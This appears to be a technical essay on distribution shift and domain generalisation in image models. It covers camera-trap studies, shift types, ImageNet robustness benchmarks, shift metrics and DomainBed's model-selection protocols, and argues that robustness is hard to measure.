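# Domain generalisation and distribution shift in attention-based models: why robustness to shift is hard to measure

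## Distribution shift, domains and attention

Machine-learning models usually work best on data that resemble their training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model is used on. Domain generalisation is the attempt to train a model that can handle this difference without using any of the new data in training. The problem occurs in medicine, satellite imaging, speech and text, and one of its best-studied cases is wildlife photography.

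Ecologists use image classifiers to sort pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras set off by an animal's heat or movement. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images taken at ten of the cameras on even-numbered days, then tested it on images from odd-numbered days at the same ten cameras and on images from nine cameras it had never seen. It misclassified 19% of the animals at the familiar cameras and 41% at the new ones. Beery and colleagues doubted that different animals explained the higher error rate, because the region was the same and the mix of species was similar. The background, lighting and camera had changed.

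Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rate to 8% at familiar cameras and 20% at new ones. The difference between the two rates shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the ratio of the new-camera rate to the familiar-camera rate rose from 2.2 to 2.4. Whether cropping made the classifier more robust therefore depends on which of these measures is used.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern with 323 cameras and 182 species in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten real-world shifts. Macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally, fell from 47.0 out of 100 at familiar cameras to 31.0 at new ones. Camera traps have since become a standard test case, and *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) calls for tests at unseen sites before anyone relies on a model in the field.

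### What can shift

Let X be an input, such as a photograph, and Y its label, such as "bobcat". The training distribution is the joint probability distribution P(X, Y) of the inputs and labels a model learns from, and the test distribution is the joint distribution of those it is evaluated on. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on examples from the training distribution that the model has not seen. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution. On whole pictures, Beery and colleagues' classifier had 81% ID accuracy and 59% OOD accuracy.

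A domain is a set of data with a common source or condition, such as one camera, one hospital or one drawing style. In their survey *Domain Generalization*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) formally define a domain as a joint distribution. Koh and colleagues treat the training data as a weighted mixture of domains, P_train = Σ q_d P_d, where q_d is the share of domain d. In domain generalisation, none of the test domains appear in the training data, so q_d = 0 for each of them. In subpopulation shift, the test domains do appear in training but in different proportions, as when a filter for toxic comments does badly on the few comments that mention a minority.

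The joint probability of inputs X and labels Y can be written as P(Y|X)P(X) or P(X|Y)P(Y), and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies distribution shifts by which factor changes. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. For example, images from a new camera have different backgrounds, but the correct label for a picture of a bobcat is still "bobcat".

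Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) gives the example of a dengue outbreak, in which more patients have the disease but it produces the same symptoms as before. Suppose that 80% of dengue patients and 10% of other patients have a certain set of symptoms. If 5% of all patients have dengue, then by Bayes' rule a patient with those symptoms has it with probability 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. If the outbreak raises the share to 40%, that probability rises to about 84%. A classifier that learned the earlier probability would then greatly underestimate the chance that such a patient has dengue.

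P(Y|X) therefore changes under label shift too. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, because the meaning of the input has changed. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy pattern in chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

Papers use these names differently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the input causes the label, as when a customer's behaviour determines whether a payment is fraud. In camera-trap data, the label (the animal) causes the input (the photograph), and a new camera changes P(X|Y), so by their definition the camera-trap failure is a concept shift. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling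 Out-of-Distribution Data*, follow the looser usage common for images and count a dog in a raincoat against a dark background as covariate shift. They use "concept shift" for the appearance of classes that were not in the training set.

Real data can also combine several kinds of shift. Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SatoyamaCT*, trained classifiers on camera-trap pictures from two Japanese regions at a time and tested them on the third. Raccoon dogs dominate in Mie, sika deer and wild boar in Wakayama, and deer and macaques in Shizuoka, so a new region brings label shift as well as new scenery. One classifier reached 84% accuracy in Mie and 82% in Shizuoka but only 59% in Wakayama, where it mistook some hares, boars and raccoon dogs for sika deer with 97 to 99% confidence. All four pretrained set-ups they tried scored 16 to 27 points lower in Wakayama than in the other two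 regions. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) studies shift at fixed cameras, where seasons, habitat and migration change both the background and the species over time.

### Generalising, adapting and rejecting

Domain adaptation also deals with a gap between training and test domains, but it allows the learner some data from the test domain, usually without labels, whereas domain generalisation allows none. Zhou and colleagues trace domain generalisation to work in 2011 on sorting cells in blood samples. Samples differ so much between patients that a classifier built from past patients fails on new ones, and a laboratory cannot gather new training data for each patient. Adaptation would be possible for a wildlife camera that has already run for a month, but not for one that has to raise an alarm on its first night.

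Detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different task from domain generalisation. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs should decline to label a fox when shown one, whereas domain generalisation requires the correct label for a familiar kind of animal in an unfamiliar setting. Inoshita and colleagues measured both abilities on one dataset. For detection they used AUROC, the probability that a picture of a new species gets a higher novelty score than a picture of a known one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overall AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.96, which is surprisingly high given the 59% accuracy on known species in Wakayama. Detection also got worse in Wakayama, so the two abilities are distinct but not independent.

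### Ordinary training and the cow on the grass

The default way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): pool all the training examples, whatever domain they come from, and look for the model f with the lowest average error,

R(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here n is the number of examples, and the loss L measures how far the prediction f(xᵢ) is from the label yᵢ. With enough examples, this average comes close to the expected loss on the training distribution, but it may not be close to the expected loss on any other distribution.

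ERM uses any feature that lowers the average training loss, regardless of why the feature works. Most photographs of cows show grass, so green ground helps a model to recognise cows in the training set and in any test set of the same kind. The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, which helps on the training distribution but can fail or reverse elsewhere. Beery and colleagues illustrated this by submitting three photographs to a commercial recognition service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For two pictures of cows by the sea, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow", though they included "mammal" for one of the pictures.

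Three pictures are too few to show a general pattern, but camera traps can lead to the same mistake on a large scale because each one repeatedly photographs the same patch of ground. If nearly all the coyotes in a training set walked past one camera, a model can use the boulder in front of that camera to predict coyotes. In-distribution accuracy can't reveal the error because the boulder is in the held-out pictures too.

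### Self-attention, pretraining and CLIP

Most current language models and many image models are transformers, which rest on an operation known as self-attention. A transformer cuts its input into pieces, or tokens, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. From each token's vector a layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying it with learned matrices. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the output is

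Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of a key. Each entry of QKᵀ is the dot product of one token's query with another token's key, a score for how much the one should draw on the other, and dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax replaces each score z by eᶻ and divides by the total for its row, so every token ends up with positive weights that add up to one. The token's new vector is the average of all the value vectors under those weights.

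A vision transformer (ViT) divides a picture into square patches and uses them as tokens. A common version, ViT-B/16, uses patches 16 pixels wide, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens, any two of which can exchange information in the first layer. In a text transformer, the tokens are words or parts of words, and the vector for "bank" can incorporate information from the word "river" elsewhere in the sentence. A convolutional network (CNN), the kind of image model that Beery and colleagues tested, applies the same small filters across the whole picture. Its early layers therefore combine only neighbouring pixels, and information from distant parts of the picture is combined only in later layers.

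The attention formula does not prioritise the animal over the grass. A ViT learns its weights in training, and it can learn to attend to the grass if doing so lowers the average error.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image encoder, often a ViT, with a text transformer. Training on captioned images moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a coyote", and picks the class whose caption vector is closest in direction to the image vector. This use is called zero-shot because it requires no training on labelled examples from the task.

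Zero-shot use depends entirely on pretraining, the long first round of training on a large general dataset. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller labelled dataset for a specific task. A linear probe needs less compute than fine-tuning because it leaves the pretrained model frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its features.

Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, gives some idea of how much pretraining and fine-tuning each contribute. Fergus took a French consortium's classifier for European animals, which builds on a ViT pretrained on a very large unlabelled image collection, and fine-tuned it on 42,719 cropped pictures covering 28 British classes. Fine-tuning needed only one graphics processor, and a tenth of the pictures gave similar OOD accuracy. Switching to a newer pretrained model, with the same fine-tuning recipe and data, raised accuracy on a separate set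 of British photographs from 88.8% to 90.6%.

### What an OOD score can mean

In *WildIng*, Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) ran several versions of CLIP on pictures from Beery and colleagues' cameras, cropped to the animals.

| Version of CLIP | Accuracy at familiar cameras (%) | Accuracy at new cameras (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 39.14 | 34.67 | 4.47 |
| Linear probe | 78.09 | 67.23 | 10.86 |
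| Fine-tuned image encoder (WildCLIP) | 91.70 | 84.47 | 7.23 |

Attention did not remove the gap in accuracy between familiar and new cameras. The zero-shot model has the smallest gap of the three, which makes it the most robust by that measure, but it is wrong about nearly two thirds of the animals at the new cameras. It also did worse at the new cameras than at the "familiar" ones, even though it had no training on labelled pictures from either group. The pictures from the new cameras are probably harder to classify.

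Koh and colleagues warn that a fall from ID to OOD accuracy may reflect a harder test. The clean comparison keeps the test pictures fixed and varies the training data. In the Japanese results, Inoshita and colleagues attribute Wakayama's low scores to regional shift, but Wakayama may just be a hard place to recognise animals. When they tested on one camera position within Wakayama after training on the others, accuracy ranged from 47% to 76%, not clearly better than the 59% they got with no Wakayama pictures in training.

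The largest drops in accuracy can be the least informative. Santamaria and colleagues trained CLIP with an adapter, a small set of extra layers, on pictures from Africa, and report that its accuracy dropped from 84.77% in Africa to 16.17% in the United States. The American pictures contain different species, so the model faced new animals and new scenery at once. The same model scored 27.45% on a second group of American cameras, which it also hadn't seen in training.

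High OOD accuracy is also hard to interpret. In the table, the fine-tuned model beats the linear probe by 17 points at new cameras but also by 14 points at familiar ones, so most of its advantage may come from being better at recognising animals anywhere. Effective robustness, the part of OOD accuracy beyond what a model's ID accuracy predicts, is meant to exclude that general skill.

A model may also do well because it has seen the test domain. Fergus found 1,039 of 21,640 candidate test images, or 4.8%, already in the training archive, and removed every sequence that contained one. Deleting copies does not by itself rule out domain contamination, where the training data includes other material from the supposedly unseen domain, such as different photographs from the same garden.

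Another possible explanation is that the model relies on features that stay predictive after the shift, such as the shape of a bobcat's ears rather than the rock behind it. Most people mean only this by robustness, but an OOD accuracy of 84% is consistent with any of these explanations.

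## How test sets create a shift

The camera-trap tests change the background, the lighting and the camera at once, so researchers cannot tell from a low score which change caused it. Other test sets give researchers more control. Many are variants of ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes such as "red fox" and "throne". Researchers can test a model trained on ImageNet on these variants without training it further.

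### Damaging the same pictures

The easiest way to create a shift is to corrupt images that already have labels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images, the held-out set on which most papers report accuracy. The corruptions include types of noise, blur, weather effects and digital defects, each at five levels of severity. The underlying photographs and labels stay the same, so any extra errors come from the corruption.

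To score a model on corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates E at the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a CNN from 2012:

CE_c = Σₛ E_{s,c} / Σₛ E^AlexNet_{s,c}.

The division adjusts for some corruptions hiding more than others, as fog does compared with a change in brightness. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, scores 76.7.

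But ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors on clean pictures, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. A second formula therefore counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

Relative CE_c = Σₛ (E_{s,c} − E_clean) / Σₛ (E^AlexNet_{s,c} − E^AlexNet_clean).

Suppose that fog raises AlexNet's average error to 80% and ResNet-50's to 60%. ResNet-50's corruption error is then 75%, which looks like a large gain in robustness. But its relative corruption error is 99%, because fog added about 36 points to both error rates. In the real results, mCE also fell a good deal from AlexNet to ResNet, while relative mCE hardly improved and may have got worse.

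Copying an mCE from one paper to another can also mislead, since researchers have prepared the images in slightly different ways, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes. A larger problem is that resistance to artificial damage may not carry over to real changes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found little or no such transfer. A good ImageNet-C score is evidence that a model can handle noise, blur and the other corruptions in the benchmark, but only weak evidence that it can handle images from a new camera.

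### Collecting the data again

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid any shift when they built ImageNet-V2 for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They repeated the original ImageNet collection process as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website, Flickr, with upload dates from a similar period, and giving paid online annotators nearly the same instructions. Classifiers' accuracy on the 10,000 new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original ones.

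Recht and colleagues traced the drop in accuracy to how they had chosen the images, rather than to overfitting from years of tuning models on the same test pictures. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, but they lost slightly less accuracy than the old ones. For each candidate image, the researchers had a selection frequency, the share of annotators who agreed that the picture showed its class. They built three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels.

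| How they chose ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Sample from images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the images with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule for selecting images changed accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst CNNs since AlexNet. The test set built with the first rule became the standard ImageNet-V2 because it seemed to match the original in difficulty.

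Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that the true selection frequencies of the Flickr pictures did not quite match those of the original ImageNet images. They compare the problem to matching a pile of coins that always land heads with coins from a pile of fair ones. If each coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will land heads every time and pass as matches for the rigged ones. Similarly, about ten annotators judged each Flickr picture, and some confusing pictures got a high selection frequency by luck. The original ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, so fewer of them got high frequencies by luck.

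A simple model shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose n annotators judge each image, and α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies in the unfiltered pool. Then a share n/(n + α + β) of the new test set has the intended distribution of frequencies, and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2, values Engstrom and colleagues use for illustration, ten annotators leave 4/14 of the test set, or 29%, looking unfiltered.

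*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* reports new labels for images from ImageNet and its replication, ImageNet-V2, with 40 annotators per image. The average selection frequency, the share of annotators who judged that an image matched its label, was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correction for bias in how the new images were matched to the originals, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore reflects a harder selection of images. It may still reveal a weakness in the models, because people classify the two sets about equally well, as Taori and colleagues point out.

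### New styles, viewpoints and places

Style benchmarks keep the classes and change how the pictures depict them. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. PACS has four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches) and DomainNet has six. For PACS and DomainNet, researchers usually train a model on all domains but one, test it on the held-out domain, and average the accuracy over the choice of held-out domain. DomainBed, a widely used test suite, sets rules for these comparisons.

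A model that recognises dogs by their fur should do badly on line drawings, so test sets of drawings expose that weakness. ImageNet-C adds fog to an existing photograph, which keeps the dog and its pose the same, but the drawings are not matched to photographs in this way. Artists choose other poses and leave out the background, so a drop in accuracy reflects every difference between the two collections, not just the change in style.

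ObjectNet varies viewpoint and background. Crowd workers photographed objects with controls on background, rotation and camera angle, so a chair may not appear upright or in a dining room. Only 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's, and a different mix of classes could by itself change a model's score. Taori and colleagues therefore compare a model's ObjectNet accuracy with its accuracy on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. They also cite a critic who found questionable labels in ObjectNet but still saw a substantial drop in accuracy after allowing for them.

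The last group of test sets holds out real places and periods. Terra Incognita, built from Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, holds out cameras. WILDS holds out cameras and hospitals, among other things, and Wild-Time uses older data for training and newer data for testing. Scores on these test sets come close to answering users' practical questions, such as whether a tumour detector will work at the next hospital. They reveal little about why the detector fails, because staining, scanners and patients can all differ between hospitals. The number of domains also limits what the scores can show, since even thousands of tissue images from one unseen hospital only measure how well the detector works there.

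### Choosing pictures that fooled a model

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They discarded a picture if any crop produced the right answer or if either version gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited each type of mistake, such as labelling a Persian cat as a lynx, to 15 pictures, and chose clear ones by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter and 80 made it into the final set of 7,500 images.

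Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of these images right. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17%.

The images the filter selected are hard partly because of the size and setting of their objects. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* that the objects tend to be small and the backgrounds cluttered or odd, as with stingrays lying on a shore. Enlarging the input from 224 × 224 to 800 × 600 pixels, with some further training at that size, raised their ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.00% to 3.91%. For a stronger CNN at the larger size, adding a detector that first locates the object raised accuracy from 7.43% to 22.31%. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) likewise reports that a higher input resolution shrank the gap between its CNNs and a vision transformer. A model can therefore score higher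 on ImageNet-A just by recognising small objects better.

Selecting test pictures by one model's errors also makes comparisons between models unfair, because it penalises models that resemble the one used for selection. Suppose that models A and B each misclassify 20% of a large pool of pictures, and half of B's errors are on pictures that A also gets wrong. On a test set made only of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally accurate on the pool. A test set made only of B's errors would reverse the result. If a third model, C, is built and trained much like A, it might also misclassify 20% of the pool but share 90% of A's errors. C would then score only 10% on the test set made of A's errors.

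The images in ImageNet-A were chosen because a CNN misclassified them, so a transformer may gain an advantage merely by making different mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues found that DeiT, a small transformer, scored 19.0%, while a CNN of similar size scored 14.6%. They suggest that the gap may also come from DeiT's training, which included Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images and had added about 4 points to a ResNet's score. Both models scored far below the human estimate, so most of the images are hard for transformers too. The selection bias still matters when comparing architectures, because the comparison relies on the few points between the models.

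Experiments on text show the same bias directly. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered the easy items out of four language test sets, using each of 18 transformers in turn as the filter. Filtering with a strong model lowered every model's score. On one set where most models had scored 80 to 90%, none then scored above 45%. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model did especially badly when it shared its pretrained base with the filter. Human annotators had also disagreed more often about the labels of the remaining items.

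Selection also distorts the relation between ImageNet-A scores and ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score near chance on ImageNet-A, while scores rise steeply with accuracy above that level. The slope changes at ResNet-50's accuracy because the ImageNet-A images were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them, so a single straight line cannot serve as the baseline for effective robustness.

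The choice of test set can change which of two models appears more robust, even when their ImageNet accuracy is almost the same. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), a large vision transformer scored 76.5% on ImageNet and a ResNet-50 scored 76.8%. The transformer scored higher than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A (6.7% versus 4.2%) and ImageNet-C (49.3% versus 46.1%), but lower on ImageNet-R (17.9% versus 21.5%).

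### Measuring the shift itself

Since accuracy depends on both the model and the test set, some researchers have tried to measure the shift separately. Zhang, He and colleagues did this in *NICO++* for several domain-generalisation datasets, including their own, also called NICO++. It has about 232,400 photographs in 80 categories. All categories share ten domains, such as grass, water, winter and dim light, and each category has ten more of its own.

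Their covariate-shift score depends only on the images. Take any two classifiers and compare how often they disagree on the training images with how often they disagree on the test images. The score is the largest such difference over all pairs of classifiers. If every possible classifier is allowed, it equals

M_cov = ½ ∫ |p_train(x) − p_test(x)| dx,

where p_train and p_test are the densities of the images. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

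The concept-shift score is the probability that the labelling rules of the training and test domains give an image different labels. Zhang and colleagues compute it once on training images and once on test images, and report the smaller and the larger value.

| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, smaller value | Concept shift, larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
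| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 |

They argue that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift, which makes it demanding, and a small concept shift, which makes it solvable. Their reasoning rests on a lower limit for the test error:

test error ≥ larger concept shift − covariate shift − training error.

For PACS this gives 0.537 − 0.325 = 0.212, so even a model with no training error would get at least 21% of the test images wrong. For NICO++ the limit is below zero, so it doesn't restrict the test error.

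The covariate-shift scores support the view that a change of background can be as large as a change of style. The concept-shift scores are harder to accept. A cartoon dog is still a dog, so the true labelling rules of the PACS domains can hardly disagree on half the images. Zhang and colleagues cannot observe those rules, so they estimate them with models trained on each domain. If a model trained on photographs fails on cartoons, its errors count as disagreement about labels, and the score then includes the failure to generalise that the benchmark is supposed to test.

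Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose to measure distortions by their effect on people instead. They object that dividing by AlexNet's errors, as ImageNet-C does, makes the scale depend on the quirks of one network. Their data cover 65 combinations of distortion and strength, with four people classifying the pictures in each. The score is

Δ = (mean logit accuracy on distorted pictures − mean logit accuracy on undistorted pictures) / s,

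where the logit of an accuracy p is ln(p/(1 − p)) and s is the standard deviation of the logit accuracies on undistorted pictures. If people fall from 95% to 75% and s is 0.5, then Δ is about −3.7. The same scale can hold blur, noise and loss of contrast.

The scores fell into four groups, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near, far and extreme. They left the extreme group out of the comparison with models because people were only guessing there. The grouping captures something about perception, since human errors were more alike within a level of difficulty than within a type of distortion.

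They then measured how closely models' errors resembled human ones, by checking whether models failed on the same pictures and whether they gave the same wrong labels. Under near shifts, CNNs made more human-like errors than vision transformers, but under far shifts the order reversed. Models trained on images and text were among the most human-like in both groups, though no model matched people as well as people matched each other. These results concern the kind of error rather than accuracy, so a transformer could be more accurate than a CNN and still fail on pictures that people find easy.

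How hard an image is for people can also differ from how novel it is to a model. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with unrelated image patches, and the best model recognised the objects far better than the best human participant. A scale based on human difficulty would class those pictures as a severe shift, even for a model that recognises the objects well.

### Which sets still separate current models

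ImageNet-C is now much less useful for testing models trained on web data. Its rules discourage training on the corruptions, but web collections contain many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues easily found such pictures in LAION-400M, a large public set of captioned web images. When they tested 58 vision models on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, the better models' scores levelled off near the top.

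Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that seldom occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. Models' scores differ much more on it. Li, Klein and colleagues take its difficulty as one sign that it is further from the training data, but this is weak evidence because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. A comparison of image features is better evidence, as it found a distance from LAION's images of about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C.

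Models also have room to improve on LAION-C. One large vision transformer correctly classified 45% of the mosaics and 25% of the patch-covered pictures. After training on the same distortions, it reached 81% and 67%, so the pictures still contain enough information to identify many more of the objects. The newest general-purpose models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, and 2026 models may have much less room to improve.

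ImageNet-A is probably also becoming too easy for the best models. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) finds that many models below 80% accuracy on ImageNet score close to zero on ImageNet-A, but that scores rise quickly among better models. In 2021, a very large vision transformer already scored 55.9% on ImageNet-A and 69.9% on ImageNet-R. Web data contain many drawings and paintings, so a web-trained model's high score on the style sets does not necessarily mean that it can handle an unseen style.

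NICO++ left models of its time more room for improvement. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training averaged 77.4% accuracy in unseen domains, against 89.3% for models that had trained on other pictures from those domains. But the NICO++ photographs came from search engines, so the training data of web-trained models may include both the domains and the pictures themselves.

Testing models on pictures from new places is still informative. In the 2026 studies, models trained on camera-trap pictures still misclassified many animals at new cameras and in a new region. Researchers can also renew such a test by putting up another camera, because its pictures can't be in any existing model's training data.

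## Holding out a domain and choosing a model

Researchers who have pictures from a new camera still have to decide which model to test on them. Models trained with different settings, such as different learning rates, can perform equally well on familiar data but differently on the new data, so the measured robustness can depend on the rule for choosing among them.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that rule explicit in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). They built DomainBed and trained about 58,000 networks to compare ERM with thirteen specialised methods on seven datasets. Two of the datasets contain small images of handwritten digits, and the other five, including PACS, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, contain larger images.

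### The protocol on PACS

PACS has 9,991 pictures in seven classes and four styles. The experiment uses sketches as the test domain and the other three styles for training.

1. Split each domain at random into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%).
2. Draw 20 combinations of settings at random. For ERM these are the learning rate, the number of pictures per training step and two settings that limit overfitting. Most other methods add settings of their own.
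3. For each combination, take a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tune it on the large parts of the photographs, paintings and cartoons. Save its accuracy at regular checkpoints.
4. Choose one model by a fixed selection rule.
5. Measure its accuracy on the large part of the sketches.

The PACS score is the average accuracy over the four choices of test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole procedure three times with new splits, new settings and new random starting weights, so a single PACS score for ERM required training at least 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 models. ERM reached 84.7% on paintings, 80.8% on cartoons, 97.2% on photographs and 79.3% on sketches, averaging 85.5% with a standard error of 0.2.

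### Three rules for choosing a model

The simplest rule is to pool the small validation sets from the training domains (photographs, paintings and cartoons) and keep the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that a model that does well on familiar domains will also do well on the held-out sketches.

A second rule imitates the real test by holding out one training domain at a time. For each combination of settings, researchers train three more models, each on two of the three training domains, and test each one on the domain left out of its training. They keep the settings with the best average result and use them to train a final model on all three domains. This assumes that a new domain differs from the old ones in about the way that the old ones differ from each other. It also takes more computation, and the models used to choose the settings are trained on fewer domains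 than the final one.

The third rule, often called oracle selection, is to keep the model that does best on the small part of the sketches themselves.

| Selection rule | ERM on PACS (%) | ERM on Terra Incognita (%) | ERM, average of seven datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation on training domains | 85.5 | 46.1 | 66.6 |
| Validation on a held-out training domain | 83.0 | 41.4 | 63.2 |
| Validation on the test domain | 86.7 | 53.0 | 68.7 |

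On Terra Incognita the choice of rule moves the score by almost 12 points, with the same training method and the same candidate settings.

Oracle selection leaks information about the test domain because it uses that domain's labels to choose which model to report. Choosing the model on one set of sketches and scoring it on another doesn't prevent this, since a model that does well on one set will usually do well on the other. Suppose the accuracies of 20 models on sketches have a standard deviation of 1 point, and nothing in the training domains indicates which models are better. Picking the best model on sketches then gains about 1.9 points on average over picking at random, and with 100 models the gain is about 2.5 points. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz expanded their search for ERM on PACS from 20 to 100 combinations, the oracle score rose from 86.7% to 88.0%, while the score under validation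 on the training domains fell from 85.5% to 85.2%.

The leak can also create a difference between methods. In Colored MNIST, one of the digit datasets, a digit's shape agrees with its label about 75% of the time. Its colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and only 10% in the third. When the third is the test domain, a model that relies on colour gets about 85% on the training domains and a model that relies on shape gets about 75%, so validation on the training domains favours the model that relies on colour, even though it will do worse on the test domain. With models chosen this way, ERM scored 10.0% and invariant risk minimisation, a specialised method, scored 10.2%. Under oracle selection they scored 28.7% and 58.5%, so the specialised method's large advantage appeared only when labels from the test domain were used to choose the model.

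Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz restrict the oracle to the last checkpoint of each run, but they still don't consider it a valid way to compare methods. They report it to show how much a better selection rule might improve results. They mainly recommend that anyone proposing a method also specify how to choose its settings, because they consider a method incomplete without such a rule.

### Two specialised methods

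Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) splits a model into a feature extractor φ and a linear classifier w. With R_d for the average loss in training domain d, it looks for

min over φ and w of Σ_d R_d(w∘φ), where w must also be the best classifier on φ in every single domain.

Suppose grass appears behind 95% of the cows in one domain and 60% in another. The best weight for grass then differs between the domains, so the condition pushes the model to drop grass from its features. The model can keep head shape if it is equally informative in both domains. In practice, implementations replace the strict condition with a penalty weighted by λ, and DomainBed's search covers values of λ from 0.1 to 100,000.

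Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps the ordinary loss but gives more weight to the domains where the model is doing badly. After each step it updates the weight q_d of domain d from that domain's current loss L_d,

q_d ← q_d exp(ηL_d) / Σ_k q_k exp(ηL_k),

and then minimises Σ_d q_d L_d. With η = 0.01, a domain whose loss is 1 higher than another's gains about 1% in relative weight per step, or a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps. This protects the worst training domain. It helps on a new domain only if the new domain resembles the hard training domains.

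### ERM against the specialised methods

Before DomainBed, papers had reported steady progress over ERM. Under one protocol, with validation on the training domains, most of that progress disappeared.

| Method | PACS (%) | Terra Incognita (%) | DomainNet (%) | Average of seven datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 86.2 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
| SagNet | 86.3 | 48.6 | 40.3 | 67.2 |
| ERM | 85.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
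| IRM | 83.5 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 65.4 |
| Group DRO | 84.4 | 43.2 | 33.3 | 64.8 |
| MMD | 84.6 | 42.2 | 23.4 | 63.3 |

CORAL, which pushes the features of different domains towards the same mean and covariance, came first, 0.9 points ahead of ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. With validation on a held-out training domain, CORAL averaged 65.0% and ERM 63.2%, which contradicts their statement that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule.

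The seven-dataset average also makes the methods look more alike than they are. Nearly all of them score about 98% on rotated digits and 52% on coloured ones, so these two datasets hardly separate the methods. On the other five, CORAL's lead is 1.3 points.

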